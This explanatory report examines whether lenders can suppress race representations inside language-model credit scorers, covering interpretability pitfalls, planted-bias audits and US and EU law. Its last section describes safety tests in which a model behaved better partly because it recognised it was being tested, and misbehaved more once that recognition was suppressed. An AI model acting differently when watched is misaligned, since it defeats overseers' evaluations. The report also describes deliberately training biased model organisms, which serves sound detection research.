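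At a strength of 40, the vector added in Gemma was about 40% as large as the representation. If the two were roughly at right angles, the cosine between the original and changed representations would fall to about 0.93. Changing only the name left the cosine close to 1. The lowest strength above zero was 5, so the researchers never steered with the difference at its natural size. The matched pairs come closest to that test, and they showed no average effect.

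*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal representations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates calculations the model does not normally perform, while still producing the result the researcher expected. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a case where researchers had already located the internal record a model used to solve a task. Steering produced the intended answer in about 64% of new cases, but the change it made was more than twice as large as a direct edit of that record and lay mostly outside the record.

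Another weakness of the comparison between layers is that the later signal may have worked better only because it was larger. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied each layer's difference by the same strengths and do not describe scaling the differences to equal length first. The race difference was only beginning to grow at layer 24 and was near its peak at layer 46. If it were ten times as long at layer 46, multiplying it by 10 there would produce as large a push as multiplying it by 100 at layer 24.

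The placebo test has the same problem. If each pair contains two names drawn at random from one group, the differences between names largely cancel out when averaged across pairs. The resulting vector is short, so multiplying it by 40 has a weaker effect on the model. The test does show that names from the same group produce a smaller average difference. To show that the direction matters as well as the size, the researchers would need to scale the placebo differences to the length of the race difference and steer again. Random directions of that length would be another useful comparison.

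The asymmetry is also hard to interpret because a model that denies most applicants may turn approvals into denials, and leave denials unchanged, whenever a large push disrupts it. The most informative comparison for the 32 white-named approvals is therefore the 31 Black-named approvals, pushed toward the white average with equal force. If those applicants were still approved, general disruption would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers included this condition, but their discussion relies on the comparison with Black-named denials.

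Steering often has a larger effect in one direction than the other, for reasons unrelated to race. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pushing models away from a bias, such as agreeing with the user, lowered its rate by up to 42 percentage points, while pushing them toward it raised the rate by at most 7.

A reviewer could ask for a check that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports for another Gemma 3 experiment. The researchers compared the changed representations with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The changed ones were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, while 90% of natural pairs had length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The researchers also checked direction. A check on length alone could miss a sideways push equal to 40% of a representation's length, because it makes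 the representation only about 8% longer. Another option is to steer along the path that natural representations follow instead of in a straight line, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes.

The mortgage study shows that Gemma represents the two groups of names differently, and that greatly enlarging this difference can change its mortgage decisions. It does not show that the difference influenced the 3,000 decisions in the matched-pair test, so the matched pairs are more relevant to a charge of disparate treatment. The steering results matter more for monitoring, because a later change to the model or its instructions could cause the difference to affect decisions.

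Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to inject group differences at sensitive layers and show that decisions do not systematically change. Such a rule would need to limit the strength of the injection, because otherwise a model could fail for its response to representations that no application would produce.

### Internal judgments of competence

A lender could also look inside the model for the judgment that race might distort, rather than for race. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this for expertise in three small open-weight models. They found an expertise direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. They then asked the models work-related questions from 20 occupations, adding statements such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm a developer".

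Steering toward expertise made the models write more complex answers, so the expertise direction affected their behavior. The researchers then measured how far each statement moved the representation along that direction. Naming a relevant occupation raised the expertise score in nearly every case, as it should. In Gemma-2-2B, white and Black users had higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, Black, Hispanic and low-income users scored high. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it changed with income.

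Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behavior can miss biases inside a model, but their evidence is mixed. The chart caption for their first experiment reports no significant differences by race or gender. For the second experiment, on hiring, the main text describes internal signals that differ between groups while hiring rates do not, but the appendix reports no significant group differences in either. With 111 résumés per group, the margins of error on most of the hiring rates were 7 to 9 percentage points, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate gap in hiring rates.

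Steering a model along a direction can change its decisions even if that direction doesn't explain how the model normally decides. In the hiring experiment, steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut the hiring rate from 95% to 41%, yet without steering, the rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones. Someone who saw only the steering result might conclude that Llama hired people it represented as experts.

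After suppressing race, a lender's engineers could still use the method to find a direction for ability to repay. They would first have to show that this direction tracks the model's ordinary scores. They could then check whether an applicant's position along it changes when they change the name. A shift would be a reason to investigate, even if no decision changed.

### How probes mislead engineers

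The most common way to check what suppression left behind is to train a new probe. If the probe can still predict race, the model still contains that information but may not use it. If the probe fails, information about race may remain in nonlinear form, as it can after LEACE.

Probes can also mislead engineers about what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on information that is merely correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own signal would allow perfect predictions. This can happen because the training they analyze maximizes the separation between two groups, and correlated information can increase that separation.

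Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for race and one for income, and the credit score equals the income number, so it doesn't use the race number. Because race and income are correlated in the training data, the probe gives race a weight of 0.8 and income 0.6. The table shows what happens when an engineer projects out the probe's direction for two applicants with the same income.

| Applicant | Race and income before | Score before | Race and income after | Score after |
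|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | 1 | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.16 |
| Second | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−0.84, 1.12) | 1.12 |

The applicants had the same score before suppression. Suppression was meant to keep race from affecting scores, but it made their scores differ because of race.

Kumar and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained classifiers that did not use a concept, then tried to remove that concept with INLP, the repeated projection method. Removal should have changed nothing, but on artificial text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the concept and the correct answer agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier had come to depend on the concept by the time its accuracy began to fall. At that point, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

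A change in scores after suppression therefore does not prove that the model had used race. *UNMASK* (2026) reports another such false alarm in a classifier of film reviews. Eight cues had passed a first screening, but a causal check found that they had no effect on the classifier. Applying LEACE to them still lowered accuracy from 92% to 72%, though this was a single run on one older model.

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept. If the classifier starts using the concept, the method has failed.

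### Interventions that open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a related error in experiments that copy part of one representation into another. Such an experiment can change the output as expected by activating a usually inactive route, even though the model does not normally use the copied information.

Their argument also works with two numbers. Suppose the first number is 1 for one racial group and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The score equals the second number, which is 0 for everyone, so race has no effect. If an engineer chooses a direction halfway between the two numbers, copying the second group's component along that direction into an applicant from the first group changes (1, 0) into (0, −1). The score falls from 0 to −1, as though the model had been using race.

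Suppressing the same direction is no safer. It changes (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), so the two groups' scores, which were equal before, now differ by one point.

Engineers are most likely to find such a direction when they search automatically for whatever changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues found examples this way in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a task that required identifying which of two people received something. Nguyen and Tan used a similar search to find their race subspace for admissions decisions.

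Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. Several of them had developed the search method in question. They showed that, in the small network Makelov's team used as an illustration, a direction the team considered obviously sound would also fail the team's own test, because leaving out its unused part removes 80% of the effect. They consider such directions a normal part of how networks store information.

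Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The directions found inside the layers in question changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solved the task 91.6% of the time. They regard the low rate as a failure to find anything, and report rates of about 85% in their own work on another model.

The reply weakens the claim that the error is common and shows that the proposed test can reject good explanations. The problem remains for a lender, because neither side disputes that an intervention can change an output through a component that had no net effect before. Such a component is less likely to explain the whole effect if the intervention has a high success rate. Makelov and colleagues argue that the error is less likely in the main representation passed from layer to layer, where the hypothetical lender removes its race direction, than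 in the intermediate numbers inside a layer. They supported their own successful example with further experiments on how the model used the direction, and a reviewer could ask a lender to do the same.

### Missing and misleading sparse-autoencoder units

Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders that Google had trained for Gemma 3 to look for information about race. At four layers, they ranked the units by how strongly their activity differed between Black and white names after controlling for the credit factors. None of the top units had a recognizable connection to race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many units, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 units are too small to isolate it.

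Recent tests make both explanations plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known concepts so they could count how many an autoencoder found. In the more realistic of two settings, where some concepts were common and others rare, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found mostly the common ones. References to a particular sorority or church are rare in loan applications, so failing to find a matching unit is very weak evidence that the model ignores them.

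Finding a convincing unit is also weak evidence. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose important parts were fixed at random values or kept close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored nearly as well as the normal ones on how easily people or programs could describe their units (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test of targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). A lender could therefore present a unit with a plausible label and a good benchmark score without showing that it matches a concept the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two autoencoders can perform alike without finding the same concepts, so an outside reviewer who trains a new one may not find the lender's race unit.

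Some evidence supports these tools. *SteerRM* (2026) used them on models that grade written answers and tend to reward attractive formatting. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers also removed information about the quality of the content, while switching off selected units largely preserved it. Formatting is much easier to define than race, though, because a symbol such as a bullet point either appears in the text or doesn't.

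### Planting a bias of known size

The errors in these instruments would matter less if a lender knew how often they occurred. A reviewer can measure their frequency with a positive control, by planting a known bias and checking whether the lender's method finds and removes it.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used such a control to judge a null result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the applicant's name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

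To find out what they could have missed, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. The lending rankings were also too imprecise to exclude a penalty as large as one that an earlier study reported for charitable aid. Planting known disparities tests the statistics of a matched-pair audit, but not whether anyone can find a bias inside a model.

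Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to make one of three biased medical errors: favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. Each training set also contained cases without the relevant characteristic, so that the model would learn to make the error only when that characteristic was present.

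An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models. It could question them and use tools that examined their internals, and another model graded its description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor identified the race bias best, then gender, then age. All the internal tools helped with race, but steering the model toward honesty lowered the auditor's average grade for age by 0.21. A lender that validated its method on a planted race bias could not assume that the method would work for age.

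The way the researchers planted a bias also affected how visible it was. Some training methods damaged the model's medical knowledge or its ability to hold a conversation. Race bias was more visible in models that retained more medical knowledge, while gender bias was less visible in models that conversed better. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend moving the trained weights partway back toward the original model. In one example, moving them a fifth of the way left the bias about as strong. Reviewers should ask for similar checks, because success with a badly damaged model may be weak evidence of success with a normal one.

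Their experiment tested detection but not removal. A standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders does test removal, on a smaller scale. As *AdaptiveK* (2025) explains, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to use gender as a clue to profession. They then switch off the 10 or 20 units most closely associated with gender and measure how well the classifier still identifies professions. *AdaptiveK* reports much better results for its own design than for others. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions how reliable such benchmarks are. This one also measures the effect on a small classifier that reads the language model's representations, not on the model's own decisions.

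None of these experiments tests whether suppression removes a racial bias deliberately planted in a credit model. A reviewer could ask the hypothetical lender to run that test. Someone outside the engineering team would make copies of the credit model and train some of them to raise the risk scores of Black applicants, by 2 points in some copies and 10 in others. Some of the biased copies would respond to names and others to colleges or neighborhoods. Other copies would receive similar training without any bias. The engineers would get all the copies unlabeled, report which ones were biased and apply their suppression method to each.

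The reviewer would then know what score each applicant should get. Suppose an unbiased copy gives an applicant a risk score of 52 and a biased copy gives the same applicant 62. Successful suppression would bring the biased copy's score back to about 52. If it instead moved Black and white applicants alike to 57, the gap would be gone but everyone's score would be wrong. Suppression should change very little in the unbiased copies, as in the check that Kumar and colleagues recommend.

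Testing more copies lets the lender claim a lower rate of missed biases. If the engineers detect the bias in all of 20 biased copies, the lender can say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 14% of such biases. If they detect it in all of 60, the limit is about 5%. The unbiased copies are used to estimate the rate of false alarms in the same way. A court would ask about both error rates, but they apply only to biases like the planted ones. A bias that a model learned from large amounts of ordinary text may be spread more widely through its representations than one added by brief extra training, and therefore harder to find and remove.

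## Whether a lender may build the control and an outsider can check it

Engineers cannot find a race direction without texts labeled by race, and Regulation B restricts how a lender may learn an applicant's race. Even with lawful labels, an applicant who is denied a loan because of suppression could argue that the lender took race into account. To check the control, a reviewer needs access to the model's internals, which most vendors do not give to customers.

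### Where the race labels come from

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about the race, color, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant or anyone else involved in the loan. Mortgage lenders and many small-business lenders are exceptions because they have to collect this information. A court or an enforcement agency can also require a lender to collect it, including through a settlement. The hypothetical lender makes unsecured personal loans, so unless it is under such an order or agreement, it can ask only as part of a self-test, a voluntary check of its own compliance. The Federal Reserve Board created the self-test exception in 2003, when it kept the ban for credit other than mortgages.

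A lender that asks applicants for information for a self-test must tell them that they need not answer, that it wants the information to monitor its compliance with ECOA, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or their refusal to give one. Some applicants will refuse, and those who answer may not be typical of all applicants.

The lender also may not use the answers for anything else. Under the commentary to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender evaluating creditworthiness may not consider information that it could obtain only for a self-test. Engineers who use the answers to find a race direction and measure how far scores move without it are testing compliance. But if they then remove that direction whenever the model scores a live application, the answers have helped shape the system that decides who gets credit. The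 lender could argue that no applicant's own answer affects that applicant's score, but the commentary does not address that argument. It would be safer to build the control from other data and use the self-test answers only to check it.

The limits differ for other prohibited bases. Lenders may ask for an applicant's age and normally have a date of birth on file, so they can label real applications by age. They generally may not ask about marital status when someone applies alone for unsecured credit, except in states where spouses own property jointly by law.

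Lenders can estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses without asking them. However, the CFPB has declined to confirm that lenders may keep doing this, and errors in the estimates can leave part of the racial difference in place.

### Made-up applicants

Synthetic applications that differ only in the applicant's name avoid most of these problems. The engineers can choose the names using public statistics on how common each name is in different groups. The ban on asking about race should not apply, because Regulation B defines a credit transaction as an applicant's dealings with a lender, and a made-up applicant has none.

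The lender still needs real applications to show that the control works on its own task, especially near the approval cutoff. It can change the names on real applications and compare the scores without knowing anyone's race. But to know whether the direction also captures signals of race in what real Black applicants write, such as a church or a hometown, it needs race labels or estimates for those applicants.

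### What the self-test privilege covers

A lender may hesitate to look for racial bias if an opponent could later obtain the results. Congress responded in 1996 by creating a privilege for self-tests, and the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* implements it. Government agencies may not obtain or use the results of a privileged self-test in an ECOA examination, investigation or lawsuit, and applicants may not obtain or use them in an ECOA lawsuit.

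To qualify, the lender must design and use the test specifically to determine whether it complies with ECOA. The test must also create information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. The CFPB's main example is sending fictitious applicants to a lender, with or without matched pairs. A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify. The regulation does not mention language models, but its wording suggests how the privilege would apply to different kinds of evidence about suppression:

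| Evidence | Privileged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of made-up matched pairs, with and without suppression | Probably | The fictitious applicants create new information |
| Scores of past applications, with and without suppression | Doubtful | The scores are new, but the lender derives them from its files |
| Approval rates by estimated race, before and after suppression | Probably not | This is a statistical analysis of existing files |
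| Records of the control running on live applications | No | The control is part of underwriting |

A test that a court or agency requires is not voluntary, so it is not privileged. The testing that Massachusetts required of the student lender Earnest would not qualify for the privilege.

If a self-test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must also take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege, even if the applicants were fictitious. Turning on suppression could be part of that action if it is reasonably likely to fix the cause of the violation. The lender must compensate real applicants only if the self-test identifies them, which a test with fictitious applicants does not do.

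The privilege helps a lender find problems but not prove compliance, because the lender loses it by disclosing any part of the results in its defense or by voluntarily giving them to an agency, an applicant or the public. The lender can share the results with an outside auditor or consultant who works for it on compliance without losing the privilege.

The existence, dates, method and scope of a self-test are never privileged. If a lender tries twelve race directions and presents only the one that passed, an examiner can ask what other self-tests it ran and how. The lender may then have to choose between disclosing the other results and leaving the examiner's questions about them unanswered.

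The privilege also does not apply to a suit under state law alone. The court may order the lender to hand over the results, but nobody can then use them in an ECOA case. Disparate-impact claims over personal loans now depend mainly on state law, so the privilege protects lenders least in the cases where they may need it most.

### Whether suppression considers race

Under the CFPB's regulation, a lender may not consider race "in any aspect of a credit transaction." It is hard to say whether suppression counts as considering race, because the lender designs it with race in mind and it can change who is approved.

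Suppose the lender denies anyone with a risk score above 50, and its model adds 2 points to the score for each unit of the race component. Suppression sets that component to zero.

| Applicant | Score without the race component | Race component | Score before suppression | Score after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 3.1 | 51.2 (denied) | 45 (approved) |
| Second | 54 | −2.4 | 49.2 (approved) | 54 (denied) |

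The second applicant could complain that he would have received a loan if the lender had not adopted a control aimed at race. The lender would answer that he qualified only because the model took 4.8 points off his score for appearing white, and that he had no right to that advantage. The control applies the same formula to every application and leaves the race component the same for everyone. Removing names from applications also requires someone to think about race and can change who is approved, yet few people would call it discrimination.

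The opposing argument is that, on a literal reading, the lender considers a racial signal in every file, even though its purpose is to cancel that signal. The code measures how strongly each application signals race and adjusts the representation by that amount, subtracting 3.1 for the first applicant and adding 2.4 for the second.

The second applicant has a better case if suppression also removes legitimate information. When the race and income directions overlap, part of the change in his score may occur because his income counts less in his favor. A lender that has measured this overlap can say how much of the change came from race and how much from income.

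The constant also affects who is approved. If the lender sets both applicants' race components to −2.4, their scores are 40.2 and 49.2 and both get loans. If it sets both to 3.1, their scores are 51.2 and 60.2 and neither does. Their scores differ by 9 points whatever the constant. A lender has a neutral reason for its choice if it fixes the constant by a rule, such as the average over all applicants, but not if it tries several constants and keeps the one that makes approval rates most equal across races.

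### Ricci v. DeStefano

The closest Supreme Court precedent, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), is an employment case. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written exams for promotion, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

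The Court also wrote that an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity while it is designing a test. Timing therefore matters for a lender. Adding suppression before the model scores any real applicant resembles designing a fair test. If the lender instead looks at a month of approvals by race, then turns suppression on and rescores the pending applications, its conduct is much more like New Haven's.

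A lender that relied on the exception in *Ricci* would need evidence that it faced disparate-impact liability. The CFPB's position is that ECOA creates none, so a personal lender would have to point to state law. If its model failed matched-pair tests, the lender has a more direct defense, because it can show that the model was reacting to race. New Haven had no such defense and did not argue that its exam graders had marked candidates down for being Black.

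### The debate over race-aware algorithms

Legal scholars disagree about whether an effort to remove racial bias from an algorithm is itself discrimination. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warned that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action." They based this on university admissions cases, in which judges increasingly demanded that each applicant be considered individually and rejected numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Suppression doesn't give anyone points for race, but it is a numerical rule built around race and applied without considering applicants individually.

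*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent, 2020) examined a more direct use of race. In one example, an employer lets an algorithm use race when it predicts which candidates for captain will succeed, to offset the disparate impact of a race-blind version. Bent wrote that the legal answers were "not clear" but found some room for such methods in existing law. Both articles appeared before 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*, so their more hopeful passages now need to be read with caution.

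Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that the debate over these techniques should start with whether they discriminate at all. Scholars who defend them as affirmative action accept that the techniques discriminate against white people and need a special justification, which the law makes very hard to provide. Kim argues that the model was not a neutral measure of merit even before its designers considered race, because people had already chosen its data and its target.

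Kim's argument fits suppression better than the algorithm in Bent's example, because that algorithm treats otherwise identical candidates differently by race, while successful suppression makes the model treat them alike. The argument is weaker if suppression only partly works or if it reverses a gap. Nguyen and Tan found such a reversal in Gemma, which went from favoring white names to favoring Black ones.

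### The federal position in 2026

Federal agencies have objected mainly to efforts to equalize results. In its 2026 rule, the CFPB expressed concern that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race. It quoted Justice Scalia, who wrote in *Ricci* that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales." The CFPB also suggested that the liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit.

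The Justice Department took a similar position when it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It argues that Colorado violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department also said the law distorts the output of AI models and forces developers to discriminate. These are one party's arguments, and equal protection limits governments, not private lenders. But they show how a federal agency might view a lender that alters its model to narrow a racial gap.

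Neither agency addressed a control that stops a model from reacting to race. Such a control serves the ban on disparate treatment, which both agencies support. The lender's reason for adopting it and the method used therefore both matter a great deal.

LEACE, the method with the strongest mathematical guarantee, may carry the greatest legal risk. If engineers fit it to real loan files, it equalizes the groups' average representations even when the groups default at different rates. In the earlier example, this gave group A a 4-point advantage over group B among applicants who would repay. An opponent could call that racial balancing. A direction computed from pairs of made-up applicants is easier to defend because the two applicants in each pair have identical finances, so the lender is not trying to remove differences in income or default.

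A lender would be in the strongest position if it found the direction using made-up applicants, set the layer and constant by written rules before launch, and recorded that the control's purpose was to stop the model from reacting to race. Its staff would also have to avoid adjusting the control to reach a target approval rate for any group. On those facts, the better view seems to be that suppression is not a use of race, but no court appears to have decided the question. The lender could not avoid the question by calling the control a special credit program, because for-profit lenders may no longer use race in such programs.

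### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

EU law deals with the labels more directly. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sensitive data include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

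The European Commission's digital omnibus proposal of November 2025 would move this permission to a new Article 4a and extend it to companies that use AI systems built by others, so a lender with a purchased model could also rely on it.

An EU lender would therefore try made-up names first and could turn to real labels if the names failed. The EU permission covers both detecting and correcting bias, while the self-test exception in Regulation B covers only testing. But the permission only allows the lender to process the data, so a rejected applicant could still claim that the resulting control discriminated.

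### What a reviewer would need

To check the hypothetical lender's control, a reviewer would need:

- the exact model weights, the instructions the model receives and the component that produces the score;
- the race direction, the constant, the layer and the text positions where the control operates;
- the texts and labels the engineers used to find the direction, with their code;
- the test applications and results, including any directions the engineers tried and rejected.

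The reviewer can use the texts and code to recompute the direction and catch clerical mistakes. But to find out whether the engineers chose their texts badly, the reviewer has to write new applications with other signals of race.

Instead of giving the reviewer a copy of the weights, the lender could let the reviewer run tests on a secure computer at the lender's offices, as long as the reviewer can read and change the model's representations. A switch that only turns the lender's own control on and off would not be a substitute, because the reviewer could not look for what the control misses.

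The lender should also record a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The reviewer can use the hash to confirm that the model under review is the one that scored applicants.

### Proof that the control ran

Evidence that the control works does not cover decisions made without it. If a server restarts with an old version of the software, the model still returns a plausible score, and staff may not notice that suppression is off. The lender can reduce this risk by having the system withhold any score unless the control confirms that it ran.

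For each decision, the lender could log the time, the score, the hashes of the model and the control, and the race component after suppression. That component should equal the chosen constant at every position, apart from rounding. The lender has good reason not to log the component *before* suppression, because it roughly measures how strongly an application signals race. Storing it beside the applicant's name would create the kind of information an underwriter may not consider. A reviewer who needs the original value can recompute it from the application.

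The lender's own software writes the log, so a reviewer should also rescore a random sample of past applications with suppression on. Suppose the reviewer rescores 300 and every score matches the one the lender recorded. If 120 of them would have received the same score without suppression, those matches are not evidence that the control ran. From the other 180, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that the control was off for no more than about 1.7% of the decisions in which suppression changes the score. The check requires the lender to keep the applications and every version of the model it used. The lender should also agree in advance how large a difference counts as a mismatch, because the same model can give slightly different scores on different hardware.

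Engineers can make the control harder to skip by building it into the weights. They change the weights to remove the race direction from the initial list of numbers for each token and from everything that each layer adds to the representation. The control then needs no separate code, and the hash of the weights covers it too. But this removes the direction at every layer, while the hypothetical lender removes it at only one, so the lender would have to repeat its tests. It would also need to keep the original weights for comparison.

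### Retesting after a change

A race direction is specific to one version of one model. If the model is updated or trained further on the lender's loan records, the old control will still run and its log will look normal, but it may remove the wrong direction.

Removing the old race direction can leave much of the difference between the groups' average representations in place, even if the direction has shifted only slightly. If a lender accepts a cosine of 0.9 between the old and new directions as close enough, √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, of that difference remains. Even with a cosine of 0.99, about 14% remains.

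Compression can cause the same problem. To run a model more cheaply, engineers often store each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The model usually performs almost as well on general tests, but its representations change slightly, and some applicants near the cutoff may get a different decision. The reviewer should therefore test the compressed model that scores applicants rather than the original.

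The lender can start by recomputing the direction after each change and comparing it with the old one. Even if the two match closely, later layers may use the direction differently, so the lender also needs to rerun its matched pairs, compare the accuracy of default predictions, and test whether the control removes a planted bias. If the instructions or application form change, the lender needs to repeat the matched-pair and accuracy checks even though the weights stay the same. In Nguyen and Tan's experiment, switching from sentences to bullet points made the model reject nearly everyone when one of the controls was applied.

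### Closed vendor models

A lender that rents a closed model cannot do most of this, because it gets only the output. It may not know when the vendor has updated or compressed the model. Regulators expect banks to understand the models they buy, but this expectation does not give a bank access to the weights.

The vendor could offer suppression as a setting, and the lender could compare scores with it on and off. A change in scores would show that the setting did something, but not that it removed race. If the scores did not change, the model might not use race, the vendor might have removed the wrong direction, or the setting might not work. The lender and its expert witness would have to rely on the vendor's description of the setting.

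With a closed model, the lender can still run matched pairs, redact applications and add instructions against bias. If it needs evidence about the model's internals, it has to use an open-weight model or persuade the vendor to let an independent reviewer examine them.

### A precedent from AI safety testing

Anthropic has used suppression in safety tests to check whether a model behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how researchers found internal representations associated with this recognition, suppressed them and repeated the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, although generally no more than earlier Claude models had. Anthropic has run similar experiments on later models.

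The hypothetical lender would use the same reasoning when it suppresses race and measures how far scores move. Anthropic's experiment is evidence that a developer can run this kind of test on a large commercial model and publish an unwelcome result. The experiment did not establish that the researchers had removed every sign of test awareness, and the extra misbehavior could have come partly from disrupting the model. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It did not leave the suppression on for customers, so the system card is a precedent for suppression as a test but not as a permanent control.
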